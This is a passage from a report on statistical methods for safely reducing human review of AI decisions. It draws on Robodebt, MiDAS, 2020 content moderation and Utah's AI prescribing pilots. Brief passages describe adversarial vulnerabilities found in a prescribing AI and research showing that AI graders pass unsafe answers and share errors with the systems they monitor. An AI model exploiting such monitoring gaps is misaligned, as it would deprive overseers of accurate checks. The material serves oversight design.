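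Without the reversals due to averaging, the rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Staff had taken some part in all of these cases, so most of the reversals came from a bad rule that staff had applied or failed to override. A crude rule can be good enough to choose cases for a person to investigate and still be far too unreliable to decide them. The district court saw no inherent problem in using averaged wages to investigate an overpayment, but considered a fraud finding based on nothing else neither fair nor impartial.

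Bad data may also have contributed. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a major fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. The fault would have existed even with investigators, but a person who opened an incomplete file might have noticed that information was missing.

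The re-examination covered only findings made after MiDAS began. Without a similar check of the fraud findings staff made before October 2013, we cannot tell how much worse the results became.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services removed its reviewers from a similar task in 2016. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces its overview. For years, the department had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income that employers reported to the tax office, and had treated a discrepancy as a reason to look further. Each year, compliance officers read the 20,000 or so files in which overpayment seemed most likely and contacted the recipients. If that didn't settle the matter, they required the employer to give details of what it had paid.

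Under the new scheme, soon known as Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total without further detail, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was above the permitted income. But by law, the benefit depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

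Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in 10 fortnights of full-time work, then claims benefit for the other 16 and correctly declares no income. The system spreads her earnings evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$300, the system calculates an overpayment of A$100 for each of the 16 fortnights. She gets a bill for A$1,600, and possibly a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. An expert report for the Commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, called averaging completely flawed and noted that it works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

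The volume also rose abruptly. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously handled in a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) reports that the department expected about 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, or 39 times the earlier annual number. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging. The department had reason to expect this, since only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots.

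Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that an early review by the Ombudsman found the new system could calculate debts accurately and did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the manual process. But the number of discrepancies measures only the data matching. It does not show how many discrepancies turn out to be debts once someone has seen the payslips, and the department had dropped that step.

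In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts from averaged tax data alone, and the Federal Court declared that such data could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The refunds cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because they covered every repaid debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including debts of people who had been overpaid.

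AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in the online phase. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the report's main message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. That is true but incomplete, because in 2015 the department had run a manual version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied. An employee following that procedure could have sent the student the same bill. The old process had protected her because the officer was expected to find out when she had worked, and had the legal power to ask her employer.

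The old enquiries also limited the harm a bad rule could do, because no department could have made them for 20,000 people a week.

### When the reviewer supplies the missing information

Besides catching errors, the compliance officers obtained facts that were in neither the department's records nor the tax office's. When the officers stopped doing this, the department left the work to recipients. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. To push people online, the department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters. It later had to take on large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

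The formulas used so far are valid only if the AI's raw error rate stays the same when review ends. The rate changes if reviewers have also been completing the files. Suppose 1,000 of the claims office's 10,000 monthly claims arrive without a repair invoice, and examiners telephone for it before the AI writes its draft. The AI then gets 500 drafts wrong, so the office expects 500 wrong decisions a month once the examiners have gone. But the telephone calls end too, and the AI gets 40% of the incomplete files wrong. It makes 450 errors on the 9,000 complete files and 400 on the incomplete ones, so the office releases 850 wrong decisions. Seeded errors would not have revealed this, because they measure only how well examiners check a draft.

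Robodebt's planners also overestimated the number and size of the debts in files that officers had never opened, and the scheme could never have reached its promised savings. Officers had always chosen the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and the Commission thought it likely that these had already yielded most of the money.

### Content moderation in spring 2020

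In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their moderators home because of the pandemic. At YouTube, software had flagged suspect videos and people had usually decided whether to remove them. The company then let the software remove more videos without human review. YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter, according to its transparency reports.

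Uploaders can appeal a removal, and a person then reviews the video. Appeals roughly doubled, to about 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Removals had also nearly doubled, so appeals stayed at just under 3% of removals in both quarters. A manager who watched only the appeal rate would have missed that appealed removals were now twice as likely to be wrong. The total number of wrong removals is unknown because most uploaders never appeal. They also had less reason to appeal than before, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes, its formal warnings, for most videos removed without human review.

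Part of the increase was deliberate. YouTube explained in August 2020 that, with fewer reviewers, it had to risk removing either too much or too little. For subjects such as violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to catch more harmful videos. The figures therefore reflect both the loss of reviewers and a stricter removal policy, and people may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown. In September, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was giving more decisions back to human reviewers.

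Between the first and second quarters of 2020, Facebook acted on fewer posts in some categories and more in others. The number it acted on for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to about 900,000. On Instagram, which it also owns, action against child nudity and sexual exploitation fell by about half. The company said that it relied heavily on people to review these posts, and that their decisions helped its software find identical or nearly identical copies. Here too, the reviewers had been supplying information as well as checking. Action against hate speech more than doubled after Facebook extended automatic detection to more languages. Facebook could not always offer appeals that spring, so a fall in the number of appeals can't be used to judge accuracy.

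### How failures become public

Gilman (2026, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) discusses Michigan and Robodebt together with the Dutch child benefit scandal. These cases were documented by lawsuits, journalists and official inquiries because so many people were harmed. If an agency dropped its reviewers and little changed, no inquiry would record it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which automated its injury coding in stages, attracted no such attention either. These cases therefore don't show how often ending review abruptly goes badly.

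The pandemic figures are less open to this objection, because lockdowns, not poor results, determined when the platforms lost their reviewers. Both companies were also publishing enforcement figures before the lockdowns, so the earlier quarters provide a comparison that the Michigan and Robodebt cases lack.

Selection also affects which figures people remember. The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from a first, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency's final error rate for the computer's findings was 85%.

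## Tests to run before each reduction in review

An organisation can most safely measure its AI's raw error rate and its reviewers' catch rate while people still check every output, because they can correct the errors the measurement uncovers. It then has to decide which results would justify less review, and how many cases it needs to distinguish a reliable system from one that did well by chance.

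### Blind review of a random sample

Suppose the claims office draws 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly claims at random. For each claim, one examiner checks the AI's draft as usual, and another decides the claim from the file alone, without seeing the draft. A senior examiner compares the draft with the second examiner's decision, without knowing which is which, and decides the correct answer. To save time, she could review only the claims where the two differ and a random sample of the rest, but the estimate would be less precise.

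She finds 50 wrong drafts, 30 of which the ordinary check had corrected. The estimated raw error rate is therefore 5% (95% confidence interval 3.8% to 6.5%), and the estimated catch rate is 60% (46% to 72%). The catch rate is much less certain because it is based on only the 50 wrong drafts. The examiners doing the ordinary check should not know which claims are in the sample, or they may read those more carefully.

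These figures are enough reason for the office to stop at its first gate. It was willing to accept a rise of half a percentage point in wrong decisions, and ending review would add about three points. A trial would only confirm this while subjecting claimants to more wrong decisions. The office would do better to look for a type of claim on which the AI makes fewer mistakes, and consider reducing review there.

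Blind review can also show how much of an agreement rate comes from seeing the draft. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies in its pilots to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, along with a measured rate of disagreement between people. Suppose two examiners, both working blind, disagree on 8% of claims. The AI can match at most one of them on each of those claims, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 96%. If examiners who see the drafts accept 98%, the drafts must have changed some of their answers. Some changes may be improvements, for example if a draft mentions a document the examiner would have missed, but the 98% is still not an independent assessment of the AI.

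The same limit applies to Legion Health's second gate, which requires over 99% agreement. Physicians who hadn't seen the AI's answers could average that much agreement with it only if they disagreed with each other on fewer than 2% of requests. If they disagree on about 9%, as the State of Utah's comparison of Doctronic's reviewers suggests, Legion's AI could average at most 95.5%. It could then pass the gate only if seeing its answers made physicians more likely to agree with it.

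### Seeded errors

Fifty real errors give only a rough catch rate. Managers can collect more evidence with seeded errors.

Suppose they plant 50 errors and examiners correct 40, a catch rate of 80%. Blind review put the rate at 60% for real errors, so the planted ones were probably easier to spot. People who invent an error tend to change something visible, such as a date or a sum, while the AI's mistakes may be omissions in a letter that otherwise reads well. An office that relied on the 80% would underestimate its AI's error rate.

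The AI's real errors make better seeds, but the choice of errors matters because those that examiners corrected earlier are likely to be the easy ones to spot, while those revealed by complaints had already got past an examiner. Errors found by blind review include both kinds. The office can change the names and dates and put each error in a fictitious claimant's file, so that no real person waits for a decision or receives a wrong letter if the examiner misses it.

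Planted errors should also be rare, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting 50 errors among 10,000 drafts raises the share of wrong drafts only from 5% to about 5.5%. Examiners who know that managers plant errors may read more carefully all year, which is useful, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the planting continues.

### Capture–recapture

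If two examiners check the same drafts separately, the overlap between the errors they find suggests how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose examiner A finds 40 errors and examiner B finds 30, with 20 in common. A has found 20 of B's 30, or two-thirds. If A finds two-thirds of all errors and she found 40, the total is 60. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 20. Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Allowing only for chance variation, the total could range from roughly 50 to 70.

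The calculation assumes that B is as likely to spot an error that A missed as one that A caught. But some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose that, besides those 60, another 40 drafts misapply a policy exclusion that neither examiner knows about. Neither list would change, so the estimate wouldn't either, but the true total would be 100 and A's catch rate would be 40% instead of 67%. Examiners who have both read the AI's explanation are especially likely to miss the same errors, so it helps if one of them works without seeing it.

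The estimate can also be too high. If A checks the sums and B checks the policy wording, their lists will barely overlap even if each is thorough. Wrong corrections also raise the estimate. If A and B each "correct" five sound drafts, with none in common, the formula gives 45 × 35 / 20, or about 79.

### Writing the gate

A gate needs a measure, a pass mark, a number of cases and a rule for what happens after a failure, all fixed before the results arrive. Doctronic's agreement has no pass marks, and the Utah Department of Commerce set no figure for the "consistent safety" it requires before the second phase. Regulators and the company could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the pilot had met that condition.

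The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists some measures for Doctronic that cannot serve as safety criteria, including the share of requests that the AI approves and the share of prescriptions that successfully reach the pharmacy. Both would be high if the AI approved everything. More usefully, physicians must also judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the medication history was accurate, and how well the AI screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. A gate could set a pass mark for each of these four judgments, so that poor interaction screening would block the next phase even if physicians agreed with nearly every renewal.

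The record of each test should also name the version of the system that passed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. The simplest protection is to repeat the test after any major change.

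Ordinary cases do not test how a system responds to people who try to manipulate it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system under adversarial use. The Office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. But patients have more reason to give false answers once no physician will read them before the prescription goes out, so a high agreement rate among honest patients is not enough. The gate could require the AI to pass a fixed set of adversarial tests.

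Someone other than the company should decide whether it has passed, as Holland & Knight describes for Utah's newer pilots.

### What no serious errors can prove

A gate often requires a period without a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). The bound is 3% for 100 cases, as in Nolla Health's first phase, 1.2% for 250 cases, as in the first phases of Doctronic and Legion, and 0.3% for 1,000 cases. With a bound of 0.3%, there could still be 30 serious errors in every 10,000 cases.

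The bound assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the bound for 250 cases rises from 1.2% to 2%. The bound also assumes that the cases are independent. Doctronic counts patients, and its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Those renewals add some evidence, but less than the same number of new patients would, because an error in one patient's history can affect all of that patient's renewals.

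Nolla requires that the AI miss no hard stops, but only patients with a condition that should trigger one can test this. If 5 of the first 100 patients have such a condition and the AI refers all 5 to a physician, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. (At that miss rate, the chance of catching five in a row is 0.55⁵, or about 5%.) Waiting for enough real patients would take a long time. Before treating anyone, a company could instead run several hundred invented patients through the system, including some who mention a pregnancy only in passing.

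### How often a weak system passes

A system can reach a threshold by luck. If an AI's true agreement rate with physicians is 93%, it will still agree with them in at least 95 of 100 cases about 29% of the time. The table gives similar calculations for the other gates in Utah, treating each case as independent.

| Gate | Disagreements allowed | True agreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
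| Nolla, at least 95% of 100 | 5 | 93% | 29% |
| Nolla, at least 95% of 400 | 20 | 93% | 7% |
| Legion, over 98% of 250 | 4 | 97% | 13% |
| Legion, over 99% of 1,000 | 9 | 98.5% | 7% |

Retrying makes a lucky pass much more likely. A company whose AI has a true rate of 93% would pass at least once about 64% of the time if it could try three separate groups of 100 patients. Frequent checks create the same problem. Utah's officials go over cumulative results with each company every month, which helps them notice harm early, but a company that could advance in the first month it met the threshold would have several chances to pass by luck. The gate should therefore specify when results are counted and how many new cases a company needs after a failure.

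A stricter rule would require the lower confidence limit, rather than the observed rate, to be above 95%. With 100 cases, that allows only one disagreement. Few weak systems would pass, but most good ones would fail too. An AI with a true rate of 97% would pass only about 20% of the time. One hundred cases are too few for a rule that is both safe for patients and fair to the company.

Testing for low error rates requires even larger samples. Suppose the claims office wants to pass a system that gets 1% of claims wrong and stop one that gets 2% wrong, using blind review to find the errors.

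| Claims checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 40% |
| 250 | 3 | 76% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 4% |

About 1,000 claims are therefore enough to compare one system with a fixed limit. To compare two procedures with unknown error rates, the office needs about 2,300 claims under each for an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

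### Severity and rare groups

An error count can hide a large increase in harm. In the earlier example, where examiners caught 90 of 100 serious errors, ending review multiplies the total number of released errors by 2.5. If the office counts one serious error as 20 minor ones, the weighted total rises about sixfold, from 390 to 2,400. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a big fall in minor errors can offset extra serious ones, so the gate should also cap serious errors.

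Doctronic's risk scores for disputed cases are more useful than a count of disagreements, but they leave out errors that the physician accepted. TechTarget reports that the physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so some scores may also come too early. If a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, the renewal may have been a serious error, but if the test is normal, the renewal was harmless. Physicians could wait for the result before assigning a final score.

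The test should count wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals separately. Physicians agreed with only about 85% of Doctronic's decisions when renewals and referrals are counted together, partly because they found many referrals overly cautious. If the test used this combined figure, a company could raise it by making the AI less cautious. Utah's officials seem aware of the danger, and have said they welcome overcaution in a new system and are not rushing to reduce it.

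A good average can also hide poor results in a small group. If 200 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims involve fires, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 20, the upper bound on the error rate for fire claims is 14%. If the office sends all 200 for blind review and reviewers still find no errors, the bound falls to 1.5%. The office can then give each fire claim less weight in the overall error rate to correct for oversampling.

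A gate can set a minimum number of cases for each group and keep full review for any group with fewer, as NICE did for patients with black or brown skin. This requires figures for each group before the gate is reached, but Doctronic's early reports to the state concentrated on core safety measures and left effects on specific groups of patients for later.

### Small losses at each stage

Suppose 2% of the decisions the claims office releases under full review contain errors, and each of three later stages is allowed an error rate half a percentage point higher than the one before. Every stage can pass its non-inferiority test, and the error rate can still reach 3.5%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces, which was itself slightly worse than an older drug.

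Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for updates to medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. One simple policy compared each update only with the version in use. Accuracy regularly declined under such policies, which did not limit the errors that accumulate over repeated tests. The policies that worked better compared each update with previously approved versions and limited the number or share of bad approvals. They controlled the decline without blocking many more of the useful updates.

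For the claims office, the main remedy is to compare every stage with full review, which keeps the limit at 2.5% however many stages there are. If one stage uses up the whole half-point, the next has none left. The office still has to allow for repeated testing. If all three stages were too poor and each had a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 14%. A stricter test at each stage would reduce that chance.

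Comparing new results with an old baseline can be unfair if the work has changed. Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same, but claims filed in a stormy winter may be harder than those filed the previous summer. The office can solve this by keeping a small random share of claims under full review, which gives it a current baseline for each comparison.

### Withholding review from a random share of cases

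All the estimates so far come from claims that examiners were also handling. The most direct test is to skip examiner review for a small random share of claims where an error would do little harm, then check those claims blind before any error can cause harm.

Suppose blind review suggests that the AI gets only 1% of claims under £200 wrong. The office handles 5,000 of these a month and draws one in ten to skip the examiner. The AI works with the instructions and tools it would have after the reduction. Its decisions wait in a queue for two days while an examiner who has not seen them decides the same claims from the files. If the two decisions differ, a senior examiner settles the claim before a letter or payment goes out. In two months the office has 1,000 claims, enough to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. It also checks a random share of ordinary small claims the same way, for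 comparison.

The test can reveal problems that blind review misses, because it also removes the work examiners do before the AI writes its draft, such as phoning for missing invoices. If one small claim in ten lacks an invoice and the AI gets 40% of those wrong, as in the earlier example, the office finds about 25 errors a month among its 500 withheld claims instead of the 5 it expected. The test would also show whether the AI makes more mistakes when its instructions no longer mention an examiner. It would not show how clerks behave once review has ended everywhere. Measuring that would take a trial that changes whole branches, such as a stepped-wedge trial.

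Prescription renewals may suit this design. A patient who asks for a renewal a week before the tablets run out will not normally start the new supply for a week, so a physician could check the renewal after issue and still cancel it in time. The Utah Department of Commerce describes physician review "soon after" issue in Doctronic's second phase. A randomized test would need a firmer deadline than that, and a comparison group of patients whose renewals physicians still review before issue.

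Claimants in such a test need not face more risk than other claimants. In the silent trial described at the start, examiners working unaided made the same mistake as the AI on 200 of its 500 wrong drafts. If the same proportion holds here, the blind check would miss two in five wrong decisions, the same share that ordinary review misses when it catches 60% of them. The main disadvantage for claimants would be a delay of up to two days. A cheaper version that releases decisions first and checks them afterwards is harder to justify, unless the office can reverse every mistake without loss to the claimant.

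Random selection spreads the burden evenly, but it does not replace consent. Doctronic's patients agree to take part and can ask for a physician at any point. The claims office could offer the same choice, but the people who decline may have more complicated claims. The results would then apply only to those who stay. Participants need a clear way to seek compensation. Utah's agreements preserve patients' legal remedies, but Mello considers the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability if its errors injure someone. The office should also decide in advance how many errors, or what kind of single serious error, would end the test.

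The most serious limit of this test is that the office can run it only where mistakes are minor and reversible. It cannot ethically skip review of a claim from a family whose house has burned down just to learn how often the AI wrongly refuses such claims, and a good result on £200 claims is weak evidence about them. For these serious claims, the office has to rely on blind review and invented test cases, and keep an examiner if those methods leave too much doubt.

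## Monitoring after review has been reduced

Once review has been reduced, most outputs take effect unchecked, and the organisation learns about errors only from the few outputs people still check and from errors discovered later. Its chance of noticing a decline in quality depends on how many outputs people check, and even more on how it chooses them.

### Errors outside the flagged cases

Under exception-only review, the claims office checks the 600 claims a month that the AI or a rule flags. Suppose again that 500 of the 10,000 drafts are wrong and that half of those are flagged. The last column of the table shows what examiners would typically find if they also checked a random 4% of the unflagged claims (376). Assume for now that they recognise every error in the claims they check.

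| | Flagged, all checked | Not flagged, true number | Not flagged, found in the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 250 | 250 | 10 |
| Right drafts | 350 | 9,150 | 366 |

Without the random sample, the office knows of 250 errors, all in flagged claims, so the flag seems to catch everything.

The sample helps only if the office analyses it correctly. If the office pools all 976 checked claims, it counts 260 errors, 250 of them in flagged claims. The flag then seems to catch 96% of errors, and the AI seems to get 27% of claims wrong. Both figures are much too high, because flagged claims make up 61% of the checked claims but only 6% of all claims.

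The weighting described earlier for spot-checks corrects this. Each of the 376 sampled claims represents 9,400/376 = 25 unflagged claims, so the 10 errors in the sample represent 250. If examiners find *a* errors among the flagged claims and *b* in the sample, and each sampled claim has weight *w*, the flag catches a/(a + wb) of all errors. In this example, it catches 250/(250 + 25 × 10), or 50%, and the overall error rate is 500/10,000, or 5%.

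This is the same verification bias that can affect studies of DERM. Begg and Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction lowers this figure to 57%.

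The corrected figure is unstable when the sample contains few errors. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the figure would have been 77%, and with one, 87%. With 10 errors in its sample, the claims office can say only that the unflagged claims contain between about 140 and 450 errors, so the flag catches between 36% and 64% of all errors.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) tested the weighting on software that searches hospital records for breast cancers that have returned. People had read every patient's file, so the researchers knew that the software found 63% of the cancers that returned within three years. They then repeatedly drew random samples of 125 patients whom the software had cleared, and used each one to estimate that percentage. The average estimate was close, at about 66%, but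 individual estimates commonly ranged from 45% to 87%.

The correction also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If examiners caught 60% of errors, they would find 150 of the flagged ones and 6 of the 10 in the sample, and the office would estimate an error rate of 3% instead of 5%. The sampled claims therefore need blind review, even if the flagged ones get an ordinary check.

### Why the sample has to be random

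If examiners choose unflagged claims that look odd, they will probably find more errors than they would in a random sample, and multiplying by 25 will overestimate the total. If they choose claims that are quick to check so they can meet a quota, the estimate will be too low.

Past human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, a general problem that researchers call selective labels. In the bail example from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them. Judges may also have information that is missing from the records, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring this leads to misleading evaluations. Even when the records are complete, standard corrections often fail, according to *Learning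 under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, for example, weighting the observed outcomes cannot help because there are none for that group.

The claims office can avoid this problem by choosing claims to review at random before anyone has looked at them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same for X-rays that an AI reports as normal without a radiologist. UK law does not yet allow such reporting. Hospitals now audit X-ray reports by looking for discrepancies between readers, which is impossible if nobody has read the image. Radiologists could instead read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reported as normal, which would also keep them in practice with normal images.

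### Rare errors

Random checks can measure how often common errors occur, but they often miss rare ones. Suppose a branch handles 1,000 claims a month and checks 100 at random. If a serious error occurs once in 500 claims, the chance that the sample contains none is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. There is a 30% chance that the branch finds none in six months, while about 12 take effect. The branch would have to check about 780 of the 1,000 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two errors in a typical month.

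Stratified sampling improves the odds of catching serious errors if the branch knows where they are likely. It divides claims into groups and checks a larger share of the risky ones. Suppose both serious errors are among 100 injury claims. If the branch checks 55 of these and 45 of the other 900, the chance of missing both falls to 20%. But if both errors are among the other 900, the chance of missing both rises to 90%. As with the fire claims earlier, the branch has to weight its estimate of the overall error rate to correct for the oversampling.

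Stratifying may do little to make that overall estimate more precise. Tang and colleagues used a pilot sample to decide how many records to check in each risk group. In simulations where the risk score strongly predicted the missed cases, this method reduced the typical error of their estimates by about 4%. On the real cancer records, the method was not consistently better than a simple random sample. The main reason to stratify is therefore to find serious errors, not to save reviewers' time.

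### A running score that triggers an alarm

In the earlier example, the AI got 1% of the 5,000 monthly claims under £200 wrong. Suppose the office has ended ordinary review of these claims, checks a random 250 a month blind, and wants to know if the error rate doubles. The sample would contain an average of 2.5 errors a month, or 5 if the rate doubled. An alarm set at five errors a month would go off by chance about once every nine months while the rate was still 1%, and would miss 44% of the months in which the rate was 2%.

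A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses the same checks more efficiently by carrying evidence over from one month to the next. Each wrong decision raises a score and each right one lowers it slightly, but the score never falls below zero. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the standard formula. If c₀ is the normal error rate and c₁ is the rate the office wants to detect, a wrong decision adds ln(c₁/c₀) and a right one adds ln((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀)). When c₀ is 1% and c₁ is 2%, these are 0.693 and −0.0102. If the scores are rescaled so that a right decision subtracts 1 point, a wrong one adds about 68.

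Suppose the office sets the alarm at 240 points and the score starts at zero.

| Error | Right decisions since the previous error | Score just before | Score just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | | 0 | 68 |
| Second | 19 | 49 | 117 |
| Third | 39 | 78 | 146 |
| Fourth | 9 | 137 | 205 |
| Fifth | 24 | 181 | 249 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off after five errors in 96 checked claims. If the errors had been 100 claims apart, the score would have returned to zero after each one. The score cannot go below zero, so a good year doesn't offset a later bad month. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, also notes this property.

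A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table gives approximate averages for the office's 250 checks a month.

| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms at a 1% error rate | Time to an alarm after the rate rises to 2% | Extra wrong decisions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 points | 14 months | 8 weeks | 90 |
| 360 points | 5 years | 3 months | 150 |

The lower limit detects a doubling about as quickly as the monthly rule but with fewer false alarms. To shorten the delay without making false alarms more frequent, the office has to check more claims. *KAISEN* (2026) found the same trade-off in tests on models that predict disease. With a low limit, the chart detected 41 of 48 artificial shifts and gave false alarms in 11 of the 48 runs. With a limit twice as high, it detected 38 and gave false alarms in 3.

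The chart is of little use for small groups. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most hospitals with only seven relevant patients a year triggered no alarm within the year, even when their results had worsened. This is another reason to keep full review for rare types of claim.

A change in the mix of cases can also make the chart misleading. After a storm, a rise in difficult claims could set off the alarm even if the AI handles each type as well as before. A risk-adjusted chart allows for this by giving each claim its own expected error rate. Even with such a chart, Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, found that the number of false alarms depends on the mix of patients, so the alarm limit may still need to change.

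### Complaints, appeals and late outcomes

Information also comes back without any checking, but each source covers only some kinds of error.

| Signal | Usual delay in the claims office | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Overpayments, and underpayments that claimants do not notice |
| Appeals | Weeks to months | The same, and cases in which people give up |
| Corrections by the payments team | Days | Wrong decisions that look plausible |
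| Final repair invoices | Months | Wrongly refused claims, if nobody does the repair |

Even a few complaints a month can help detect a rise in errors. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors a month on small claims, half of them against the claimant, and one in five of those claimants complains. The office would receive an average of five justified complaints a month. If errors doubled, it would receive about ten. If errors hadn't increased, ten or more would arrive by chance in only about 3% of months. But this works only if claimants remain as likely to complain. If the office leaves its telephone number out of a new letter, complaints could fall by half even though errors have doubled.

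Serious errors do not necessarily lead to more reports. Nash and colleagues consider reports of harm insufficient for monitoring AI that reads X-rays, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

Late outcomes can reveal errors that everyone missed at the time, as interval cancers do in breast screening. But the decision can change the outcome. If the AI refuses a claim for a leaking roof and the owner can't afford the repair, there will be no invoice to show what it would have cost. Invoices therefore provide evidence about the accuracy of the AI's payments but almost none about its refusals. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where an AI's advice may alter the result that would have shown whether the advice was right. It notes that a comparison group handled without the AI can help, though ethics or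 regulation may rule one out.

Software can also track an AI's inputs and outputs without data on which outputs are right. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The platform flagged unusual images, most of which had quality problems that staff could fix, and the share of images in which the AI reported each finding stayed mostly stable. Accuracy can change even when that share is stable, because extra misses and extra false alarms can cancel out. Over three months, readers' agreement with the AI rose at one trust but not at the other, and the researchers took the rise as a possible sign of automation bias.

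### AI graders as substitute reviewers

An AI grader, or AI judge, could read all 5,000 small claims for less than the cost of a few examiners, but it may miss the errors that matter. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of a system that advises on the care of children. Given a simple pass-or-fail instruction, AI graders passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In other research the paper cites, graders were good at detecting added or altered facts in clinical notes but did little better than chance at detecting missing ones.

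Graders also tend to make the same mistakes as the systems they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies. Models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

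Using several AI graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied, but on the main test the larger group's majority vote was no more accurate than that of the three strong models. A different type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for such decisions.

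These results come from test questions and paired responses, not insurance letters, so the office would have to measure its own grader's errors by having people check a random sample of claims, including those the grader passed. Sending only disagreements to an examiner would repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis.

### Combining many AI grades with a few human ones

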